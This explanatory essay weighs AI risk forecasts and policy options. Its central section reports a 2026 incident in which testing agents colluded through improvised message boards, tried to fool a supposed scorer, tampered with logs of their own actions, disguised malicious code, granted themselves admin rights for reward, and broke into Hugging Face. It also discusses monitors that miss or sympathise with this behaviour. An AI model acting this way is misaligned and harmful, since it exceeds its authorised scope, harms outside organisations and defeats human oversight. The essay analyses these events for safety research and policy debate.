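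If the time horizon doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. This is exponential growth. The AI 2027 model gave a lot of weight to superexponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time. The total time for all the doublings, in months, is

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60.

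The horizon therefore becomes infinite after five years. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the sum, so this is true whether today's systems can handle tasks of one second or one day. A forecast built on such a curve depends mostly on the assumed 10 percent, even though it can appear to come from measurements.

There are reasons to expect some acceleration. AI that helps with AI research could shorten later doublings, and a system that could do human work of any length would have no finite horizon. But these reasons don't show how large the speed-up would be or when it would start. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models to make decisions, but its author had also distrusted the curve and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when running the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands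 too close a fit to past data.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and accepted parts of it. He had already released an updated model that month, which titotal thought answered some of the objections but not most. The forecasters defended publishing the least bad model they had, partly because doing so let others see and criticise their reasoning. In December they replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

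In their February grading, the authors also conceded that a graph they had shared contained an error. METR's measurements were moving at 66 percent of the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 104 percent of the pace of a central curve from the model itself. In August they wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to full automation, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate. The authors now also use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and of AI companies' revenue.

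So titotal was right about the model's main weakness. METR found that progress has sped up at Anthropic, but that does not justify the old curve, because the model's assumptions about the size and timing of the acceleration were unsupported.

### Forecasters who expected too little

People who made less dramatic forecasts have not done better overall. In August 2025 Todd joined a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). He predicted that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for all three groups, but AI reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do three-hour tasks 80 percent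 of the time, on METR's measure, and it reached that level in April.

Experts were even further off about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. The forecaster who gave 60 percent for 2025 was wrong, but probably much closer than the median researcher.

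Even people who work on measuring AI have been surprised. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best system would be able to complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By March a new model had already reached about 12 hours, so she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low. METR had few tasks long enough to test that model, so the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, which will make later forecasts harder to grade.

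The errors went in both directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of the year, and it was 81. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI was beating expectations on many tests.

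Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to arrive late, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. How far they trust benchmarks as a guide to human-level AI is a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the start-up that criticised the Sable story.

### Are probabilities of catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

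Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from a physical model, but anyone estimating the risk of extinction by AI has only personal judgement. A forecaster's good record with elections doesn't show that we can trust their judgement about an event that has never happened.

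In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Waiting for the result would not settle the disagreement either, because nobody could check the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and survival would be only weak evidence. The experts' estimate gives humanity a 97 percent chance of surviving until 2100, and the superforecasters' estimate gives it 99.62 percent, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03.

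The institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But accuracy on these questions was not clearly related to people's estimates of existential risk, so it gives little reason to trust either group's long-term estimates.

A defender of risk estimates can accept all this and reply that many decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth and cost one ten-thousandth of the harm a catastrophe would do. The measure is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 percent. Both groups' medians are well above that, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the measure cost ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 1 percent, and only the experts would support it.

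Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the one-tenth reduction is also a guess, and that a reasonable person might put the risk far below 0.1 percent. So the reply works best for cheap measures whose benefits people can check another way. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger when measures are expensive or coercive, because the decision then depends on a number that nobody knows how to test.

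### From capabilities to misalignment

Accurate forecasts about capabilities are weak evidence about who is right on misalignment. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that people can check a benchmark score but can't grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. *AI 2027* did make one related prediction, that there would be no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The grading post mentions a possible counterexample, the 2025 episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but leaves open whether it counts because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

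Accurate forecasts also favour one view over another only if the two views predicted different things. Suppose a pessimist and an optimist about alignment both gave the recent progress in AI a 40 percent chance. They deserve equal credit for that forecast, so it gives no reason to prefer either one's view of alignment.

Capability forecasts bear most directly on the first of Carlsmith's six premises, that people will be able to build advanced planning systems at an affordable cost by 2070. He gave this premise a 65 percent chance of being true. If recent progress made it certain and his other estimates stayed the same, his estimate of the total risk would rise from about 5 percent to about 8 percent. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether such systems would seek power in ways their developers did not intend, and whether people would stop them.

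## What does the behaviour of existing AI systems show?

People can learn little about whether AI will be misaligned from accurate forecasts of what it can do, but they can observe how existing systems behave. In 2026, AI agents being tested broke into computers that nobody had asked them to touch. If such incidents confirm the general case for concern, its defenders no longer need to rely on stories about the future.

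In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the evidence was far from showing this. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but whether it would hit was already determined, and more measurements gave the answer. The risk of a nuclear war in the next decade is not speculative in this sense, because it depends mostly on how events unfold, which research today can't settle.

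In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discussed, because they doubted its assumptions about how people use technology. They argued that a system has to behave well in less important decisions before a company trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole, its makers would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They regarded deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a system's internals and surround it with several defences. They also expected agents trained to maximise a single long-term objective to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

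### What evidence would count

People can check claims about how AI systems and companies behave. Catastrophic misalignment would look less speculative if AI systems kept the same unintended aims from one task to the next, hid those aims from people, or resisted correction. It would look less likely if better training made such behaviour disappear even as systems became more capable.

The asteroid YR4 stayed the same while astronomers measured it, but developers keep replacing their AI models. Research might show that a particular model is safe without showing that its successors will be. In this respect, the risk from misalignment is more like the risk of nuclear war, because it depends partly on what people decide to build.

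### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others, and switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

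OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it.

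The agents could have submitted those answers and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, though OpenAI was not using such a check. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the supposed check, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find clues about the scorer. They got into the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

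Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, “However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue.” An early account had sounded more innocent, with a Hugging Face employee telling Fortune (2026) that the agent “wasn’t trying to break things” and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset using somebody else's email credentials. The investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where it tried to.

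### Bounded misalignment

In July, before OpenAI had disclosed the attack, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026) gave a relatively reassuring account of such failures in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinion. He argued that the misalignment of current models is "bounded", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is related to the task. The model may follow the letter of its instructions but ignore their purpose, or, to finish the task, break rules any user would expect it to keep. In his view, it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

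Barak thinks the behaviour of current models is informative because they can already carry out long plans. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and a summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. He accepts that hidden goals could still emerge in more capable models, but he expects careful monitoring to reveal the change.

If misalignment is bounded, developers can use AI to monitor AI. A monitor might miss something, but it would not collude with the system it was watching, so adding monitors would make detection more likely. If all the systems shared a hidden goal, extra monitors would be useless. Barak thinks bounded failures could still be extremely harmful in high-stakes work, including AI research, where each generation of models might pass its faults on to the next.

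The agents' motives in July mostly fit his account. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts at the tasks. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent and finding solutions or other attempts for about 30 percent. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions. But both motives come from the test the agents had been given.

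The attack also doesn't look like the work of a system with a secret long-term plan. Such a system would have good reason to behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, whereas these agents exposed themselves for a test score. At least 20 percent of the agents studied were interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. They nearly always wrote about fooling the automatic scorer and rarely about deceiving people. In one of the clearest cases of deceiving people, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

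Other findings fit less well. Barak's argument for AI monitors assumes that systems with different instructions won't join forces, but hundreds of agents with different tasks did. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. The organisers recruited agents that were running out of computing budget and pressured those that hesitated. An agent that abandons its task to help others with theirs is not simply trying too hard to do what it was told. One could still call the failure bounded, since the agents all wanted to beat the same scorer, but the term would then exclude much less than Barak suggests.

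OpenAI has a more ordinary explanation. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. That would explain the cooperation without assuming a hidden goal, but training would still have produced behaviour that the developers did not intend.

Nobody tested whether a monitor would have sided with the agents during the attack. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the transcripts and reports that the system would have flagged many dangerous actions. This supports Barak, although the company was assessing its own safeguards. The outside investigators had a more worrying experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, which they relied on because there was far too much material to read. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying,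 and its account of the malicious code did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. A monitor can therefore be too lenient without conspiring with anyone. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Barak was right that there would be warning signs, but OpenAI didn't act on them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another board, but they decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July so many agents were using the service behind the board that it crashed, and OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company fixed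 the weakness they had used and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents had a new board running the next day. If misalignment does stop being bounded, monitoring will help only if people understand what they see and respond to it.

### A faulty test or a fault in training

OpenAI calls the attack an “outlier scenario” that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages from other agents. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that they expected things to work this way, with developers withdrawing a system that misbehaved in testing.

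In their example of the robot, testing keeps a bad system away from anything important, but in July the test itself harmed another company. Training also rewarded some of the bad behaviour instead of eliminating it. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that had no setting for the time. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time, and received a reward for doing so. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the prototype, and that unauthorised probing of the surrounding systems also became more common in at least one of them.

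The earliest message board came from tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, one agent was filling in a spreadsheet and another needed a file about proteins, but neither could get the material it needed. The spreadsheet agent tried to break through to the internet, and the other left a note asking for the file. Switching off safeguards for hacking tests therefore can't be the whole explanation. Impossible tasks are a better explanation, since 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the July board were among the 198 that no model had solved. People often ask for things without knowing that they are impossible, so this cause won't be confined to tests.

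A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement, but companies run many agents. For example, if 2 percent of 30,000 agents would try to break into something, the reduction would leave six instead of 600. A few may be enough to start a large attack when agents can share what they find. In July a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. The next day it worked out how to extract private files, and hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours.

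Whether July was an outlier also depends on how often similar incidents happen elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 percent). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to the Anadolu news agency. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Several companies therefore have the same kind of problem, but these reports don't show how common it is in ordinary use, because many of the best-documented cases come from security tests, where developers ask models to attack systems and closely examine what they do.

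Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report is weaker evidence than the July transcripts, because outsiders know much less about what the model did. But since this model was intended for the public, the problem is harder to blame on one research prototype. The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will hold back a system that fails its tests, at least when they notice the failure before release.

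The independent investigation left out the questions that would help most here. Its agreed scope did not cover whether the July attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't run new experiments on the prototype, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions was removed without explanation. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and to find out what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones, preferably with help from independent researchers.

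### Which premises the incidents support

The July attack strongly supports the first step in Grace's outline of the case for concern, that capable systems will probably be goal-directed. The agents worked towards the same result for days, divided up the work and changed their approach when something failed. The attack also supports the claim that developers can't reliably give a system the aims they want. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as “misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks”. Neither point requires a forecast for these systems, but extending them to future systems requires an argument.

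The evidence on whether ordinary goals lead systems to seek power is more mixed. In July the goal was only to pass a test, yet 66 of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators classified showed an interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. That is more direct evidence than any analogy with chess. But the incident also gives some support to Svarc's objection that having a use for some power is not a reason to take as much as possible. One of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When the agents it had assigned to check found no connection, it seems to have lost interest in the attack.

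The incidents don't support Grace's second step, that what such systems want would be about as bad for people as an empty universe. The aims in the July transcripts came from the task, and there is no sign that they would have lasted beyond it. The models did carry over habits from training, such as persisting, cheating and helping other agents. Those habits could do great harm in a more powerful system, even one that isn't hostile to people. But it would take further evidence to show that they become lasting aims, or that such aims would be incompatible with human survival.

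The incidents also don't show that AI systems can take control from people. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, even though a simple cheat would have worked. In that sense they were as ineffective as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, although they still harmed Hugging Face. When the company revoked their credentials, some of the remaining agents noted the loss of access and waited. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but OpenAI shut them down once it understood what was happening. The independent investigation didn't cover that period. The damage was also tiny compared with the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

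Misaligned AI has already caused harm, so that risk is no longer speculative. Catastrophic misalignment is still a speculative risk by Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, because nothing observed so far rules out a true risk of zero. But one of their main reasons for doubting it now looks weaker. They expected obvious misbehaviour to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, but when OpenAI found in early July that agents had taken administrator control of one of its systems, it repaired the system and restarted the tests two days later.

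## What harm comes from fitting policy to the wrong future?

The planning form of the objection assumes that nobody yet knows which future is coming and that a policy helpful in one future can do serious harm in another. It doesn't need the forecasts to be wrong. Most people who worry about AI accept the first assumption, so this form is harder to answer than the claim that catastrophe is improbable or unforeseeable.

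### Nonproliferation against resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a dilemma between two futures. In one, AI becomes a superintelligence that people may be unable to control. In the other, AI is a "normal technology" that may matter as much as electricity did but remains a tool people use for good and bad purposes.

Nonproliferation suits the future with a superintelligence. It includes export controls on hardware and software, licences for building or distributing powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If only a handful of organisations have dangerous systems, governments can watch all of them.

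If AI is normal technology, restricting it to a few permitted companies does harm in several ways. Those companies gain power because they face less competition. Many products depend on the same few models, so a single flaw exposes them all, much as worms spread in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside the permitted companies have the deep access that safety research needs. A society that has relied on keeping AI out of the wrong hands is badly prepared when somebody steals a model.

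To build resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor want defences where attacks happen. They give the example of a criminal who asks an AI model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. The request doesn't reveal whether the email is for fraud or marketing, so a developer who tries to block such requests will either turn away honest customers or miss the criminal. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also want defenders to have powerful AI to find flaws in their own software first. If developers made their models useless for finding flaws, determined attackers could still train their own.

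But Narayanan and Kapoor say wide access is dangerous if AI is hard to control. Open models would help govern AI if it is a normal technology, but they could release a superintelligence that nobody can stop.

They doubt that policymakers can avoid this by compromising. Containing a superintelligence requires central control, while protecting people from one another's use of AI requires dispersed power. For example, a government might license the largest models and let anyone publish slightly weaker ones. It could end up with a more concentrated industry and still have no protection from an uncontrollable system.

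This shows that a compromise can fail, but not that every compromise will. A licence that covered only the few largest training runs might do little damage to competition, because hardly anyone can afford those runs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how quickly the harm grows as restrictions get tighter. Their own advice also favours one future. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and open release for now, though they admit this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They also recommend that governments get better at changing course.

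They also doubt that nonproliferation would work in the future it is meant for. Many organisations have published their methods in full, the cost of training is insignificant to a state, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms keep lowering it. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Bengio is more hopeful in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, because very few companies make the most advanced chips and governments might require chips that run only approved code. He accepts that this could fail if someone finds a way to train powerful AI with far less computing power, and he wants it to be one of several layers of defence.

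### Control against distribution

Barak describes a similar trade-off in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Some dangers are reasons for more control, such as reserving the best models for governments and trusted organisations, or keeping AI research secret. Others are reasons for more distribution, which means giving many people access to AI and making its use by governments and AI companies more visible. Barak worries most about concentrated power. He doesn't want AI or a small group of unelected people to be in charge, even if everyone is well off.

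He considers each danger separately rather than choosing one policy for all of AI. In computer security, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because it makes bugs cheaper to fix and could give even a small charity round-the-clock protection. He thinks distributing AI matters at least as much as controlling it in this area. He is less sure about biological weapons. Models that refuse dangerous questions can give society more time, but open models keep improving, so society should use that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA and prepare faster vaccines. If he is right, a government can be strict about biology and relaxed about software, which makes compromise look more promising than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

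Barak also sketches how control could end in disaster. People blame AI for job losses, and public opinion turns against it. Terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and bars new models from general release, so the best AI is available only to the companies that build it and to national security agencies. Rumours spread about what these hidden systems can do. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

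This story has as many details as other AI scenarios, so by the conjunction rule it is just as improbable. But it is a reasonable illustration, because no AI system in it has to seize power and the disaster comes partly from a measure that people thought was safe.

Barak advises keeping restrictions narrow and aiming them at specific, measurable risks. This works well for biological weapons, because testers can check whether a model gives useful help, but less well for loss of control. A system that hid its aims would look safe in tests, and Barak expects testing for such scheming to get harder as models improve. A government that waited for a clear measurement might get it only after the system was powerful enough that it no longer needed to hide its aims.

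Bengio would resolve the dilemma differently, by sharing power over the organisations that build the most advanced AI instead of sharing their models. He thinks the cost of training will leave only a few such organisations, whatever the law on open release. He would require them to put independent scientists and representatives of the public on their boards, disclose what their systems can do, and let trusted outside researchers examine the code without taking it away. If this worked, a country could have few builders without those builders holding all the power. However, it wouldn't remove the danger of many products depending on the same model, and the companies with the most power to lose would have the strongest incentive to weaken the rules.

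### Reasons that sceptics could accept

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to nonproliferation for a reason that doesn't depend on how well it works. They hold that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop a model limits freedom in a way that paying for better defences doesn't. Adding up expected harms and benefits hides this difference, because nobody knows what number to put on breaking the principle.

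Narayanan and Kapoor think the principle also explains some of the politics. In 2024, companies protecting their own interests joined scholars and advocates of progress in opposing a proposed AI safety law in California. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates believed the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons didn't convince anyone who rejected the bill's unstated premises.

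The principle can also support restricting developers. Releasing a system that might become uncontrollable puts everyone at risk, and the belief that it is safe is controversial too, so anyone who reasonably rejects that belief can object to being exposed to the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that state coercion needs a stronger justification than a private company's decision does. That may be true, but states often stop private activities that endanger other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want highly consequential uses of AI to be regulated.

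Bengio thinks it's obvious to anyone who believes in democracy that elected governments, rather than company executives, should decide when a model is too dangerous to publish. That leaves open what evidence they need. A government can justify a rule about containing AI agents during tests by pointing to the break-in at Hugging Face, which people who expect AI to be normal technology can check for themselves. But a ban on training larger models because superintelligence would kill everyone depends on a forecast that many of those people reject.

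### Planning for the worst

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) that if governments base policy on constant fear of the worst cases, “best-case scenarios will never come about”. He contrasts two starting points for policy. Under the precautionary principle, developers may not release a new technology until they prove that it will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they may release it unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm.

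Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023) applies this argument to AI. He argues that people learn to use a technology well through trial and error, so regulators who prevent the trials also prevent the learning. The results are products that nobody makes, higher prices and fewer jobs. Thierer says that regulation stopped this kind of learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He also expects bans and pauses to be futile, because major powers won't give up AI while their rivals develop it. He was still defending permissionless innovation in a podcast described in RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025).

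A permanent ban on advanced AI would go too far because it would forfeit the best outcomes, while a delay would mostly postpone them. Bengio argues that if rapid progress might double human life expectancy but might also kill everyone, it would be better to slow down and cure cancer a bit later. Some people would die of cancer before the delayed cure arrived, so his argument requires the danger to be large enough, and the delay useful enough, to justify those deaths.

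Thierer accepts that precaution can make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as examples. Human extinction caused by AI would be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. People disagree about whether it is probable or immediate, so applying Thierer's rule to AI requires the same forecasts that the planning objection was meant to avoid.

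Waiting until the danger is immediate may also leave governments too little time to respond. Bengio points out that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to establish, while nobody knows when AI will match human experts.

Trial and error has a limit too, because people can learn only from errors they survive. Thierer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making this point about existential risks, and replies that stopping technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe. This is a good argument against stopping all invention, but Bostrom proposes only slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect people.

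### An invented example with three policies

A small example shows how much the choice of policy depends on the size of each harm. Suppose AI will either be hard to control or be an ordinary technology, and a government has three options. It can restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers, spread it as widely as possible, or prepare by strengthening society's defences while leaving development mostly free. In the invented numbers below, zero is the best possible result and lower numbers are worse.

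| Policy | AI is hard to control | AI is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | −20 | −30 |
| Spread | −100 | 0 |
| Prepare | −60 | −5 |

If p is the probability that AI is hard to control, the average result of each policy is

Restrict: −20p − 30(1 − p) = −30 + 10p

Spread: −100p

Prepare: −60p − 5(1 − p) = −5 − 55p.

Spreading is best if p is below about 11 percent, preparing is best from there to about 38 percent, and restricting is best above that. At 20 percent, for example, the averages are −16 for preparing, −20 for spreading and −28 for restricting. So two people who agree about every number in the table can want opposite policies if one puts p at 5 percent and the other at 50.

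Someone who thinks nobody can estimate p needs a different rule. One option is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future. If AI is hard to control, the best available result is −20, and the regrets are 0 for restricting, 80 for spreading and 40 for preparing. If AI is ordinary, the best result is 0, and the regrets are 30, 0 and 5, in the same order. Restricting therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 30, compared with 80 for spreading and 40 for preparing.

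To know whether a policy is robust, we have to know how it does in each future, because a middle course can still do badly in one of them. Preparing sounds moderate, and it does nearly as well as spreading if AI is ordinary, but it leaves people much worse off than they needed to be if AI is hard to control.

The regret rule's obvious weakness is that it ignores p, the chance that AI is hard to control. Under the rule, restricting AI would be the right choice even if p were one in a million. People who reject all probabilities may not want to follow it in that case.

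Narayanan and Kapoor would also dispute the −20, since they doubt that anyone can enforce nonproliferation. Suppose that AI is hard to control, that restrictions hold only half the time, and that when they fail, the result is as bad as if AI had spread freely. Restricting then averages −60, halfway between −20 and −100. This is no better than preparing, which does much less harm if AI is ordinary. Restricting would then never be the better choice, however likely AI was to be hard to control. Supporters of nonproliferation therefore have to show that it could be enforced, because even someone who is certain that superintelligence is coming can reject it on these grounds.

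### Do robust plans exist?

titotal, who criticised the forecasting models behind AI 2027, urged people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that would go badly wrong if the forecasts failed. A published reply questions whether such plans exist in AI governance, where timing matters a great deal.

A government's options over the next five years are very different from its options over several decades. Somebody who expects human-level AI within a few years might go straight into state policy, while somebody who expects it in 30 years might do better to spend a long time building expertise. A plan designed for both timelines could work poorly in either case.

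In the example, if preparing gave −75 and −20 instead of −60 and −5, it would not be the best policy at any probability. Spreading would be best below about 27 percent and restricting above that, so a government would do better to choose one of those two policies, even if it was unsure which was right.

According to the reply, a person who ignores AI is also making a bet, that it will change little, and so is a government that keeps its present laws. titotal aimed the warning at people who react too strongly to forecasts, but far more people hardly react at all. Plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty should allow for the possibility that AI changes society within people's lifetimes.

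Inaction also relies on a guess about the future, but it may still be the better choice. The reply includes the concession that overreacting could turn out to be the more harmful mistake in AI governance. If officials pass strict laws because of a forecast that fails, for example, the public may not listen to the next warning.

Whether a robust plan exists also depends on who is planning. One person can't easily follow two careers, but a society can have some people preparing for rapid change and others for slow change. Laws are less flexible. A ban on open models, for example, doesn't work unless it applies to everyone in a country.

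People's forecasts also determine their policies less neatly than in the example. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their forecast and treats AI as potentially the most transformative technology in history. Yet it accepts that their conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could still hold, partly because slowing down defenders while attackers improve is especially dangerous if AI is so powerful.

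### Losses that people can't undo

Bengio argues that uncertainty is a reason for caution. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system smarter than people behaves as its developers intend, and the possible losses include human extinction. He therefore wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. If people are too cautious, they can relax the rules later and recover much of what they missed, but they may not get another chance if they are not cautious enough.

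One worry is that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite loss is too much to risk. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, then any chance of it seems to justify any sacrifice. Bengio replies that the probability isn't tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction-level harm. He also thinks losses can be unacceptable without being infinite. He partly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, since he accepts that such survey answers are not enough to drive policy on their own.

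Releasing a model's weights is the clearest example of a decision that people can't reverse. A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. When Bengio wrote, he thought publishing models might still do more good than harm, because it helped academic safety research and the models didn't yet seem capable of catastrophe, but he worried about more capable ones. The inability to recall copies is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to promote open release and be ready to change course, because a government that changes course can stop only future releases.

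Being able to reverse a policy can be worth a lot. Suppose that, in the invented example, people in the future where AI is ordinary discovered this after a few years and lifted the restrictions. The harm from restricting in that future might fall from 30 to 10, and restricting would be the best policy whenever p was above about 11 percent, rather than 38 percent.

Critics doubt that governments would lift the restrictions. Barak warns that a pause in AI development could entrench today's leading companies, just as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had tested nuclear weapons before it. He thinks countries judged the treaty worthwhile despite this, but AI has many more peaceful uses. Verifying a pause could also require very intrusive inspections, which might concentrate power further. A company that owes its position to a licence will want to keep the licensing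 system, and a government with sole control of the best AI could use it against the people who would vote to end that control.

This kind of loss could be permanent too. Bengio himself fears that advanced AI could help autocrats stay in power and even lead to an autocratic world government. Thierer quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that it makes no sense to avert a catastrophe with steps that create catastrophic risks of their own. People therefore have to compare how likely and how bad each permanent loss would be, because irreversibility doesn't automatically favour restrictions.

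Some restrictions are more dangerous than others. Barak was pleasantly surprised that AI 2040 Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, also includes measures that distribute power, such as complete transparency about research and wide access to AI. He thinks a pause that countries can verify should remain an option. Extinction is also more certain to be permanent than a company's dominance, which a later government might break up.

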